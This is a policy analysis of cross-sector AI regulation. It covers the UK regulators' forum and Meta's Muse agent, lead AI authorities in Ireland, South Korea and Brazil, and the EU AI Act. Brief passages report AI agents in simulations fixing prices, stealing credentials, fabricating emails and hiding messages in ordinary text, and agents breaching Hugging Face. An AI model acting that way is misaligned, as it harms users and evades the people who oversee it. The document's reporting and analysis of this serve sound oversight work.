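No regulator in Britain, the EU or the United States appears to be explicitly responsible for measuring what one model does across all the firms that use it. The CMA comes closest on prices, because it actively screens markets for algorithmic collusion. Wrongful rejections get less scrutiny. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues observe that hardly anybody has studied correlations across models or among firms that share an algorithm. The UK regulators' forum discussed pricing agents in a March 2026 paper on agentic AI, but Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) says the forum's proposed next steps amount to little more than research and dialogue.

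Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. In lending, the FCA could do something similar through its existing supervision of lenders. It could have every lender assess the same thousand invented applications, all of which ought to qualify, and count how many no lender accepts. The FCA would not need the developer's help to do this.

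A high count would not prove that a shared model was the cause. Lenders also buy credit files from the same few agencies, so their errors were never fully independent. To separate the two causes, the FCA would have to know which model each lender uses and run the test again with the credit files held constant.

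## The UK regulators' forum and the launch of Meta's Muse agent

In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the obvious place to compare one model's effects on borrowers, patients and shoppers. Its four members are the CMA (competition and consumer law), the FCA (finance), the ICO (data protection) and Ofcom (communications). In November 2026 they had to deal with Muse, a personal AI agent launched by Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Muse can send emails, shop online and renew car insurance, so it falls within most of these areas at once.

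### A forum without powers of its own

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the forum in July 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. *DRCF* (Rijo, 2026) illustrates the need for it with the box on a news site that asks visitors to accept tracking. The ICO enforces the rules on consent. If a dominant platform designs the box to steer people towards sharing data with it rather than with its rivals, the CMA also has an interest. An advert on the same page for an unregulated investment would concern the FCA.

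No statute created the forum. It makes no rules, takes no enforcement decisions and cannot instruct its members. The members fund it equally, and the chair rotates among their chief executives. About 20 full-time staff do the central work, some of them on loan from the regulators. Each autumn the forum asks companies, campaigners and academics where the rules overlap or clash, and each spring it publishes a plan for the year.

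The DRCF mostly produces joint statements, advice and papers on new technologies. A pilot called the AI and Digital Hub gave companies free, informal answers to questions that involved more than one regulator. Its successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, began with a series on AI agents. From that work, the DRCF concluded that agents act at machine pace while "assurance runs at human speed", and that it becomes unclear who is liable once an agent makes its own decisions.

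Regular contact of this kind can help with the "no total" gap. Ofcom could mention a fault in a telecoms company's assistant, and the FCA could then check whether any bank uses the same model. But nobody at the meeting could make the FCA check. Ofcom might also be unable to share the details, because a regulator needs a legal provision, called an information gateway, to pass confidential information to another regulator. Membership of a voluntary forum does not create one.

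Every other British regulator, including the MHRA and the Bank of England, is outside the forum, as is the AI Security Institute. Of the four organisations that received the faulty update in the opening example, the bank, the telecoms company and the shop each have their main regulator in the forum. The clinic's main regulator is outside it, although the ICO could ask how the clinic handles patients' records.

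The ICO changed its legal form on 30 September 2026, when it became the Information Commission, with a board instead of a single commissioner. It kept the same functions and still uses the initials ICO.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

The forum's modest role fits the government's wider policy. Since a white paper of March 2023, British governments have asked existing regulators to use their current powers to apply a few broad principles to AI, such as safety, transparency and fairness. One good reason for this is that the FCA knows what a fair mortgage sale looks like and the MHRA knows how to judge a clinical trial, while a new AI regulator would have to learn both. Another is that existing law applies to a new product from its first day, whereas the attempt to bring chatbots like Grok under the Online Safety Act will have taken more than a year.

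Ministers restated the policy in a letter of 28 January 2026. MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026) reports that the letter went to 19 regulators, including the ICO, the FCA and the CMA. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, then business secretary, asked each regulator to publish a plan by May and report every year on how its approach had helped innovation and growth. They wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, more data for developers, and "sandboxes" (supervised trials) where uncertainty about the rules was holding products back.

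Kendall and Kyle asked regulators to make their approval processes work for products that are regularly updated after approval, a request that bears directly on the faulty update. A regulator could respond by quickly checking each new version or by simply reducing the obstacles to releasing it.

The letter is mainly about growth, and it treats each regulator separately. It asks regulators to work with their sponsoring departments but not with one another, and it doesn't assign any of them to look for faults that appear in several sectors. The Bank of England sent its own reply to the chancellor and the secretaries of state on 1 April, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026). Nineteen plans may well improve supervision in their respective fields, but someone would still have to compare them to notice what they all leave out.

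### The board that the Lords proposed

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on communications and digital policy described the forum as "a small step in the right direction". As Rijo recounts, the committee objected that the forum had no statutory basis and no power to direct its members. The committee wanted Parliament to turn it into a Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between regulators.

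Google's plan to stop other firms from tracking Chrome users through third-party cookies shows how regulators' demands could conflict. The change might have been good for privacy, but it might also have made advertisers more dependent on Google. If the ICO had insisted on it while the CMA prohibited it, Google could not have obeyed both, and no higher body except the courts or Parliament could have settled the matter.

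The government rejected the committee's proposal in March 2022, arguing that a board with legal power over the regulators could "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability". Parliament gives each regulator its own duties, and each one answers to Parliament and the courts for how it carries them out. If a board instructed the ICO to give way to the CMA, a person whose privacy suffered would not know whose decision to challenge. A minister would also find it easier to pressure the board's chair than to pressure four independent regulators.

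The Google case gives some support to the government's position. The CMA and the ICO worked on it together without needing anyone to arbitrate between them, and in February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. However, both regulators wanted to agree, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when regulators don't.

For a general-purpose model, the Lords' proposal would have solved only part of the problem. The committee was worried about regulators making conflicting decisions, whereas Buzbee's theory is about regulators all failing to act. A power to resolve conflicts doesn't obviously cover a case that no regulator wants to take. A board could deal with neglect if it could also assign a case to one of its members and make that member report back, but it still could not give its members a power over developers that none of them had. The government's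 point about accountability also applies to the current arrangement, because if four regulators overlook the same harm today, MPs have to question four chief executives, each of whom can reasonably say that another regulator should have acted.

### From a forecast to a product

The forum saw early that AI agents were coming. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, the regulators expected consumers to benefit from agents that handle "life admin", such as booking holidays and renewing insurance policies. Most agents then in use needed close supervision and could take only a few steps, for example to submit an expense claim.

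The paper also describes dangers seen in simulations. Besides fixing prices, agents stole other users' credentials, fabricated emails and hid messages inside ordinary text, as Lewis Silkin noted. These results are a useful warning but do not indicate how often a commercial product would behave this way. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* points out that one agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at the same time, and so expose gaps that sector-based rules were not meant to fill.

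On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents and how they planned to work together as more people use them. By 9 November, Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to Ingham (2026) in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*.

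On 16 November the regulators wrote to the chancellor, the secretaries of state for culture and for business, and the minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and a statement of what they expect from companies that bring agents to market. The range of recipients suggests that responsibility is nearly as scattered within the government as among the regulators.

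The letter includes a complaint that, although some companies had come to the regulators early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the sentence, which names no company. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, thought the regulators were well ahead of ministers. He pointed out that the government had published no position on agents that use public services for people, for instance to claim a benefit or renew a licence. He worried that if the government waited, it would let technology companies set the terms.

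The complaint also shows how much the regulators depend on companies to come forward. Medical device makers and banks have to satisfy a regulator before launch, but British law doesn't generally require a company to show anyone a consumer agent first, even one that can spend people's money. If a company talks to the data protection regulator but not the financial one, the forum lets the first tell the second about the planned launch. This is perhaps the most important thing the forum did in this case.

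### What each regulator did about Muse

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November. Clifton (2026), in *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, called it the first agent launched in the country by a Big Tech company. Adults can use it through its own apps and website or inside WhatsApp, and Meta's British partners include Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Currys and easyJet. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) lists the safeguards Meta announced: Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, it needs the user's approval before buying something or sending an email, and a second "security agent" monitors it. Meta may have planned all of these before it spoke to any British regulator.

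**The CMA** got the most visible result. In its launch-day statement, the CMA (2026) says Meta told it about the launch several weeks earlier, and the two then discussed consumers' statutory rights. Meta changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer for consumers". The CMA expects a supplier to explain an agent's risks to people at sign-up, give them easy control over what it can do, and avoid surprises in the small print about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

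It is hard to judge how much this achieved, because the CMA has not revealed which clauses changed. The CMA describes a discussion with Meta, although the headline of Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) suggests an order. Users would gain considerably from a new clause that made Meta pay for Muse's mistaken purchases, but very little if Meta only reworded a disclaimer. The CMA is still talking to Meta and intends to review how Muse works in practice.

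The ICO had also spoken to Meta before the launch, mainly about whether users and the wider public can understand and control what Muse does with their data. The wider public is affected because an agent that reads somebody's inbox also reads what other people have written to them. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the regulator can examine the technology and users' experience and feedback as the product develops. The statement does not set out what Meta will report, how often or for how long.

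The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) appeared on the day Muse launched. It addressed the whole industry and named no company. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), its main message for technology companies is that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. Parliament decides which services require authorisation, and the FCA says it will use its powers against anyone who offers those services without permission.

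Car insurance shows how an agent might move from giving information to carrying out a regulated activity. Muse could remind a driver that her policy expires on Friday, which is only information. If it compares six policies and recommends one, that begins to look like advice. If it then buys the policy, it may be arranging insurance, which is generally a regulated activity when a business does it for other people. Requiring her to tap "approve" first is a limited defence for Meta, because a human broker also needs the client's approval and still needs a licence. But an agent that only fills in the forms on a broker's website might count as the customer's tool rather than as a broker.

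*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA warned that a product can be outside the rules at launch and come under them later as it develops. It also told banks to work out how they would recognise a customer's agent, what the agent has permission to do, and whether to accept a payment it orders. These questions apply whichever company built the agent, so even if Meta never needs a licence, the FCA can influence Muse through the banks, which can refuse the agent's payments.

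**Ofcom** had the smallest part. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) names the other three regulators as those that issued warnings, and Ofcom does not appear to have published a statement about Muse. That morning it released research on chatbots in general, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (Ofcom, 2026), which found that children are ahead of adults in using them and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

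The Online Safety Act probably explains much of this. A private exchange between one person and an agent is mostly outside the Act, as it was with Grok's standalone app. But the law firm Ashurst points to a passage in the forum's March paper suggesting that a provider could count as a regulated search service if its agent gathers or compares content from other sources. If that applied to Muse, Meta would have to assess and reduce the risk of Muse sending a Christmas shopper to a fraudulent shop. The government's plans to extend the Act to tools that act on a user's behalf would give Ofcom a clearer role.

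### Coordination, legal powers and Meta's consent

Through their joint work, the regulators produced a common account of the law, warned ministers, and issued statements that companies could read together. The CMA and the ICO published joint tips for users, such as starting with the most limited settings. The four regulators also share an online form where people can report consumer rights, privacy or payment problems with Muse or any other agent.

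The form may be the most useful of these for the "no total" gap. If 50 people report that Muse missed a cancellation fee, some on phone contracts and some on insurance, the reports arrive in one place and somebody may notice the pattern. But the form works only when people know they are using an agent. The bank customer who wasn't told about her early-repayment charge was talking to her bank's assistant, and the patient may never have seen the summary that left out a drug. Neither could name the model, so neither would think to fill in a form about AI agents.

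Meta probably made its concessions more because of the regulators' separate powers than because of the forum. Those powers would have given it reason to listen to each regulator even if the forum had never existed. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. The ICO can demand information, carry out inspections and fine companies up to 4% of turnover. It is a criminal offence to carry on a regulated financial activity without authorisation.

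Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the forum added to that. It may have kept the regulators from giving Meta contradictory instructions and made it harder for the company to tell one regulator less than it told another. Meta also had commercial reasons to cooperate, because its retail partners would not want to be linked to a scandal in the weeks before Christmas.

Several parts of the outcome depended on Meta's agreement. Meta chose to tell the CMA about its plans, and it changed its terms without an order. The monitoring scheme is voluntary, so if Meta stopped sending reports, it would break a promise but not necessarily a law. The ICO could then use its formal powers, but these are slower and better suited to a specific suspicion than to a product that changes every few weeks. The voluntary arrangement still gave the regulators some influence before anyone had complained, which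 an investigation rarely does. A company with less to lose in Britain, or one that answered inquiries the way xAI answered AFP, might not have cooperated at all.

On its own terms, the sector-led policy worked fairly well in this episode. Within weeks, and without a new law, the regulators identified the product, explained the rules and got at least one change made. Muse had been available in Britain for less than two weeks by early December, so there is no evidence yet on whether people are better protected.

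### A harmful purchase and a faulty model

Muse was also a convenient case, because the forum's members know shopping, personal data and payments best. Suppose a man tells Muse that his back hurts. Muse suggests ibuprofen, he approves the purchase, and a supermarket delivers it. Pharmacy reminders in his inbox show that he takes tablets for high blood pressure, and taking both drugs damages his kidneys.

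None of the four regulators has the medical expertise to judge that advice. The CMA could ask whether Meta was clear enough about what Muse can't do, and the ICO could ask how Muse used the information in the man's inbox. The MHRA has the expertise, but Muse is probably not a medical device if Meta makes no medical claims for it. The shared form does not mention health, so he might not think to use it. If he did, somebody at the CMA would have to decide to call a regulator that was not part of the preparations.

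This weakness would be fairly easy to reduce. The forum is voluntary, so its members could invite the MHRA and the Bank of England to join, or at least to take part when a product is likely to affect them, and they could add health to the form. A larger group would be slower to agree, which is presumably one reason to keep it at four members. The MHRA could contribute its knowledge, but joining would give it no new power over Muse, because its membership would not change whether Muse counts as a medical device.

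A flaw in the underlying model would be harder to deal with. Suppose the model behind Muse tends to leave out exceptions. The CMA could require Meta to stop misleading shoppers, and Meta could comply by adding a warning or a second check to Muse, but any other product that used the model would still have the flaw. The ICO could go further only where the flaw involved personal data, and the FCA only where it affected a regulated service or a firm the FCA supervises. The regulators were at least dealing with Meta, rather than with a start-up that had built its agent on another company's model.

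The regulators might not learn about such a flaw. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 prompted Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to write to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in September. She asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers are still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told the chair of another committee that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules need to respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That could include a law on developers, but he did not promise one.

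Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) calls on the government to introduce an AI bill with binding duties on companies at every stage from development to use, and an independent oversight body with the powers and money to enforce them. Its signatories are mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy, but duties that begin at development would also apply to a fault that a developer passes on to a bank, a clinic and a shop. The signatories also complain that the government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to a parliamentary report on AI and human rights.

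## One authority in the lead in Brazil, Ireland and South Korea

None of the four British regulators could have ordered another to take on Muse. Ireland and South Korea have passed laws that put one public body in the lead on AI, and Brazil's Congress is considering a bill that would do the same. These lead roles carry very different powers, and the weakest involves little more than hosting meetings.

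### What a lead authority can do

A law can give a lead authority some or all of five powers, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. It convenes the other regulators so that they exchange information.
2. It serves as the single point of contact, where the public, companies and foreign governments send complaints and questions.
3. It issues common rules, such as one definition of a reportable AI incident for banks and clinics alike.
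4. It settles disputes, for instance when the financial regulator wants a model withdrawn and the health regulator wants to keep it.
5. It has residual jurisdiction, so it can act where no other regulator is competent.

A single point of contact could help a good deal with the faulty update, because complaints about the bank, the clinic, the telecoms company and the shop might all reach the same office. Residual jurisdiction would help less, because most of those organisations already have a regulator and little would be left for the lead authority to cover. It would be more useful in a case like Grok's private images, which fitted none of the existing definitions.

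A legislature can also grant a stronger power without a weaker one. None of the five powers includes a right to question the developer, so the law has to provide that right separately.

### How common the different approaches are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* offers the most detailed count. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and pending bills of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They kept 101 documents that deal with general-purpose models or with risks specific to them, and coded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

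The researchers found 382 provisions, of which 97 are in documents that govern a single sector. Ten jurisdictions have both sector documents and horizontal ones, which deal with AI in general. Nine have only horizontal documents, and South Africa has neither kind. But the horizontal documents include strategies, voluntary guidance and bills that may never pass. Only 22% of all provisions are in binding law, and only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide rules in force that require developers to assess their models' risks.

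Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions apply to the companies that provide AI. Of those 25, only four examine the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

A lead authority with strong powers is rare. The documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role. The researchers classed nine as dedicated AI regulators, but five of those are institutes that test or study models and have no enforcement powers. No document in the sample creates a body to combine reports about several models or several sectors, so the "no total" gap is open in all twenty jurisdictions.

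These counts describe legal texts, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it is not legally enforceable. The researchers also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold in countries outside the sample, such as Ireland.

### Ireland: fifteen authorities and a coordinator

Every EU country must name national authorities to enforce the AI Act. Ireland gave most of the work to regulators it already had. The Irish Times (2026) counts 15 competent authorities and describes the country as "spreading the burden widely".

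The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, passed by the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), became law on 21 July and adds a central body called Oifig IS na hÉireann, the AI Office of Ireland. The Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes the legislation as a national implementation measure that supplies the institutions, procedures and penalties through which the EU's rules operate in Ireland.

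The Irish Office must coordinate the other authorities, help them share information, support joint investigations and give them access to technical experts. It must also set up a forum for them and act as the single point of contact. So it clearly has the first two powers on the list. It can also "encourage consistent implementation" of the EU's rules, but that is weaker than a power to make rules that bind the other authorities.

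One addition is a national AI register, in which the Office must record prohibited AI practices, serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and any other incidents that the EU Act requires companies to report. A regulator that receives a report of a serious incident must send the Office a copy. If a medical regulator and a financial regulator each received such a report about products built on the same model, the Office would have both reports.

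The register would still miss much of the harm from the faulty update, because a serious incident under the EU Act means something like a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. A dangerous summary of a patient's records might qualify, but a missed early-repayment charge would not. The register will also probably contain few entries for some time. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

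Irish law also gives regulators an information gateway, which membership of the British forum does not. Two authorities can sign a co-operation agreement to exchange the information they need to enforce the AI Act. The agreement must also let one authority leave a matter to the other, but only if it is satisfied that the other is dealing with it. This is a sensible answer to the "no initiative" gap, because an authority has to find out whether anybody else has taken a case before leaving it alone.

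The Office can do less when no regulator wants the case. It can pass a complaint from the public to a regulator, but that regulator may decide to take no further action, and the Act does not let the Office require it to act. The Act also gives the Office no power to decide between two authorities that disagree. It can bring them together and offer expert advice, but if they still disagree, each can follow its own view until a court or new legislation settles the question.

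The Act also does not clearly give the Office residual jurisdiction. The powers to inspect companies and order them to stop belong to officers of the market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on the market. According to RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the government's outline of February 2026 would have made the Office one of these authorities. The Act as passed does not list that role among the Office's functions, although a minister could add functions by order or change the regulations that designate authorities. For now, the Office may take "such other action" on a complaint as it thinks appropriate, but the Act states few powers it could use to do so.

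Ireland's market surveillance authorities can demand documentation, training data and, in some circumstances, source code from providers of high-risk systems, including some foreign companies. Refusing is a criminal offence. Once the high-risk rules apply, the financial regulator could ask an American company how it built a system it sold to Irish banks for scoring loan applicants. But if that system ran on another company's general-purpose model, the European Commission would supervise the model, and the Irish Office's role would be to forward the complaint.

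Matheson reported that the minister announced the Office's establishment on 30 July and expected it to be operational by 2 August. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointments on 5 August. The Office has started, but four months is too short a time to show whether 15 regulators will listen to it.

### South Korea: a ministry with duties to enforce

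South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The lead body is the Ministry of Science and ICT, a government department rather than an independent regulator. Unlike the Irish Office, it enforces duties on companies itself.

Some of those duties are light, such as telling users that they are dealing with generative AI. Companies have more duties if their AI is "high-impact", meaning it can significantly affect people's lives or rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Further duties apply to high-performance models, whatever they are used for. The developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the ministry the results.

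The Act's implementing decree defines high-performance models narrowly. According to the twenty-jurisdiction study, a model must have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training and must also meet tests of how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but fall outside the Korean class, even if many banks and clinics in Seoul used it.

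Within that class, the Korean approach suits cross-sector faults rather well. The study found that the Act refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, the areas where a widely used but unreliable model would do its damage. The Act does not mention catastrophic risks such as help with weapons.

The Act applies to AI generally unless another law has specific provisions, so the science ministry can act even if no sector regulator has jurisdiction. The value of this residual jurisdiction depends on which duties apply. If a general chatbot is neither high-impact nor high-performance, the ministry can enforce little beyond the labelling rules.

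If the science ministry and the financial authorities disagreed, the ministry could not overrule them on its own. The question would probably go to the national AI committee, which the president chairs, or to the cabinet. Unlike Ireland, South Korea therefore has a way to settle such disputes, although the decision would be political.

The two may not learn of the same problems. The Act and its decree create no channel for reporting serious incidents. Under separate, voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, firms should tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that might become a systemic risk. A bank could follow these guidelines in full, and the lead ministry might still not learn of the incident. A draft notice on high-performance models, which the government was consulting on in the summer, may close part of this gap.

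The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so the ministry can regulate foreign developers. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets a size threshold, such as an average of one million daily users in Korea. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop a violation. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer.

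For now the ministry is not collecting even that. It announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries. Amazon sells AI services in South Korea, so it has an interest in gentle enforcement. Still, a grace period is reasonable if companies don't yet know what the law requires.

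At an event in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised South Korea's AI Basic Act for leaving it unclear which companies bear which duties, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang also thought the law did too little to establish responsibility and compensate people when an AI system acting on its own causes harm.

### Brazil: residual jurisdiction, on paper

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 grants residual jurisdiction the most clearly of the three. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would set up a national system for regulating and governing AI, coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD. Regulators such as the central bank would keep their powers over AI in their own sectors. A permanent council would bring the regulators together, and a committee of experts and scientists would advise them.

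As coordinator, the ANPD would represent Brazil abroad, issue general rules and sign agreements with the sector regulators on how to divide the work. Where an economic activity has no specific regulator, the ANPD would have full power to make rules, inspect companies and punish violations.

In the case of the faulty update, the ANPD's residual power would probably cover the online shop, because retail has no sector regulator, though consumer protection authorities could act too. It might also cover the developer, because arguably no sector regulator supervises the building of general-purpose models. The ANPD could then examine the model itself. A developer might reply that a model used in banking is the central bank's concern and a model used in clinics is the health regulator's. If that argument succeeded, the ANPD would lose this power over the most widely used models, so the final law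 should settle the point.

The Senate's text does not clearly let the ANPD overrule another regulator. One of its stated aims is to strengthen the sector regulators' powers in harmony with the coordinator's, and it relies mainly on agreements between the regulators. According to the twenty-jurisdiction study, the bill lets the sectoral authority set the deadline for reporting a serious incident, so a bank and a hospital might have different deadlines for reporting the same fault in the same model.

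The bill would also place duties directly on developers of general-purpose systems, with fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. The ANPD has some experience confronting foreign technology companies. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its models, then lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users better and let them object. But the ANPD acted under data protection law, which would not obviously cover a model that merely leaves out exceptions.

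None of the new system is in force. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, delayed the vote. He said the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. If the deputies change the Senate's version, the bill has to go back to the Senate, so the ANPD's role could still change.

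Meanwhile, Brazilian bodies with narrower mandates have made their own rules. The National Council of Justice requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral court has issued binding rules on synthetic campaign material. Brazil has 18 binding provisions in the study's sample, more than any jurisdiction except the EU. They come from criminal, judicial and electoral law, so they give little protection to the customers of a bank or a shop.

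### Whether the lead authority would be any good at it

The three arrangements are too new or too hypothetical to show how a lead authority performs, so arguments about them are based mostly on the legal texts and on experience in other fields.

The lead authority may know too little about the sectors. A science ministry cannot judge whether a summary of a patient's records is safe, and a data protection authority has no particular expertise in mortgages. All three countries therefore leave such judgements largely to the sector regulators. The lead authority would mainly need to understand models, which a medicines or banking regulator may not. This is a good division of labour if the lead authority can hire people with that knowledge. Otherwise it could miss dangers, as AIG's supervisor did, while others assumed its supervision was competent.

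An authority may also see every problem in terms of its original mission. The ANPD might look for personal data in a case where the actual problem is bad medical advice. The risk in South Korea is that the science ministry also promotes the industry it supervises. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that, under amendments in force since July, public bodies are to consider AI products and services first, and that parliament is working on further laws to develop the industry.

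Ireland created a new body rather than giving the lead to an authority with an existing mission, but the new body's functions include promoting AI innovation. The enterprise minister appoints its board and can direct it to follow government policy on AI. The Act exempts coordination, information sharing and access to expertise from such directions, which protects the functions that matter most when a model causes harm in several sectors. An existing authority has the advantage of starting with staff, legal experience and a reputation. Brazil's ANPD, for example, has already been in a dispute with Meta, which arguably prepared it better for dealing with foreign developers than any experience a new office could gain in its first year.

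Sector regulators may also resent a lead authority and tell it as little as possible. Letting it overrule them would end some disputes, but would raise the accountability problem that led the British government to reject a statutory board. Ireland's requirement that regulators send the lead authority copies of incident reports is a more modest remedy, and it doesn't depend on goodwill.

The lead authority will need the sector regulators' cooperation in any case, because they often have more influence over firms. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, 55 provisions are formally guidance but come from a body able to enforce them, and 15 of these are in five documents from the financial sector. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored its central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence, which a new AI office would have no power to revoke.

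Regulators leaving AI to one another may be a greater danger than rivalry between them. Once a country has an AI office, a busy financial or medical regulator can easily decide that AI is now somebody else's job, which is the abdication Marisam warned about. The Irish rule on standing back guards against this, but only between authorities that have signed an agreement, and the Act does not require one.

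## The EU AI Act and its office for general-purpose models

Ireland's AI Office can only forward a complaint about a general-purpose model, because the EU's AI Act reserves supervision of these models for the European Commission. The Commission supervises them through its own AI Office, in Brussels. Since 2 August 2026, the Brussels office has been able to demand a developer's test results, examine a model and have it withdrawn from the European market. No British regulator has such powers over models in general. It is less clear whether the Brussels office could use its powers against a model that is merely unreliable, like the one that leaves out exceptions.

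### Rules for products and rules for models

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules for it depend on its purpose. The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation. It classes some other uses as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit decisions, and requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot suppliers must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry few or no duties. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

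The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of which products use the model, and only the Commission enforces them. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls the combination a "hybrid" system of enforcement.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The developer of any such model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

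The developer must also share some of its documentation with companies that build on the model, so the start-up behind the symptom checker would learn something about the model's abilities and limits. But the developer would not have to show that the model gives safe medical advice. The start-up would usually not take over the developer's duties if it gave the model some extra training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

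### Models with systemic risk

Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

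In practice, classification depends mostly on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

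The Act only outlines the duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with the details. Under its safety chapter, developers always have to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. These are all frontier risks, meaning severe risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights.

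Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta publicly refused in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for intentional or negligent breaches, for withholding information, or for refusing access to a model. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with about $20,000 under South Korea's equivalent.

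### Who supervises what

The Act divides supervision as follows:

| What needs supervising | Who supervises it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The general-purpose model itself | The Commission, through the AI Office | 88 |
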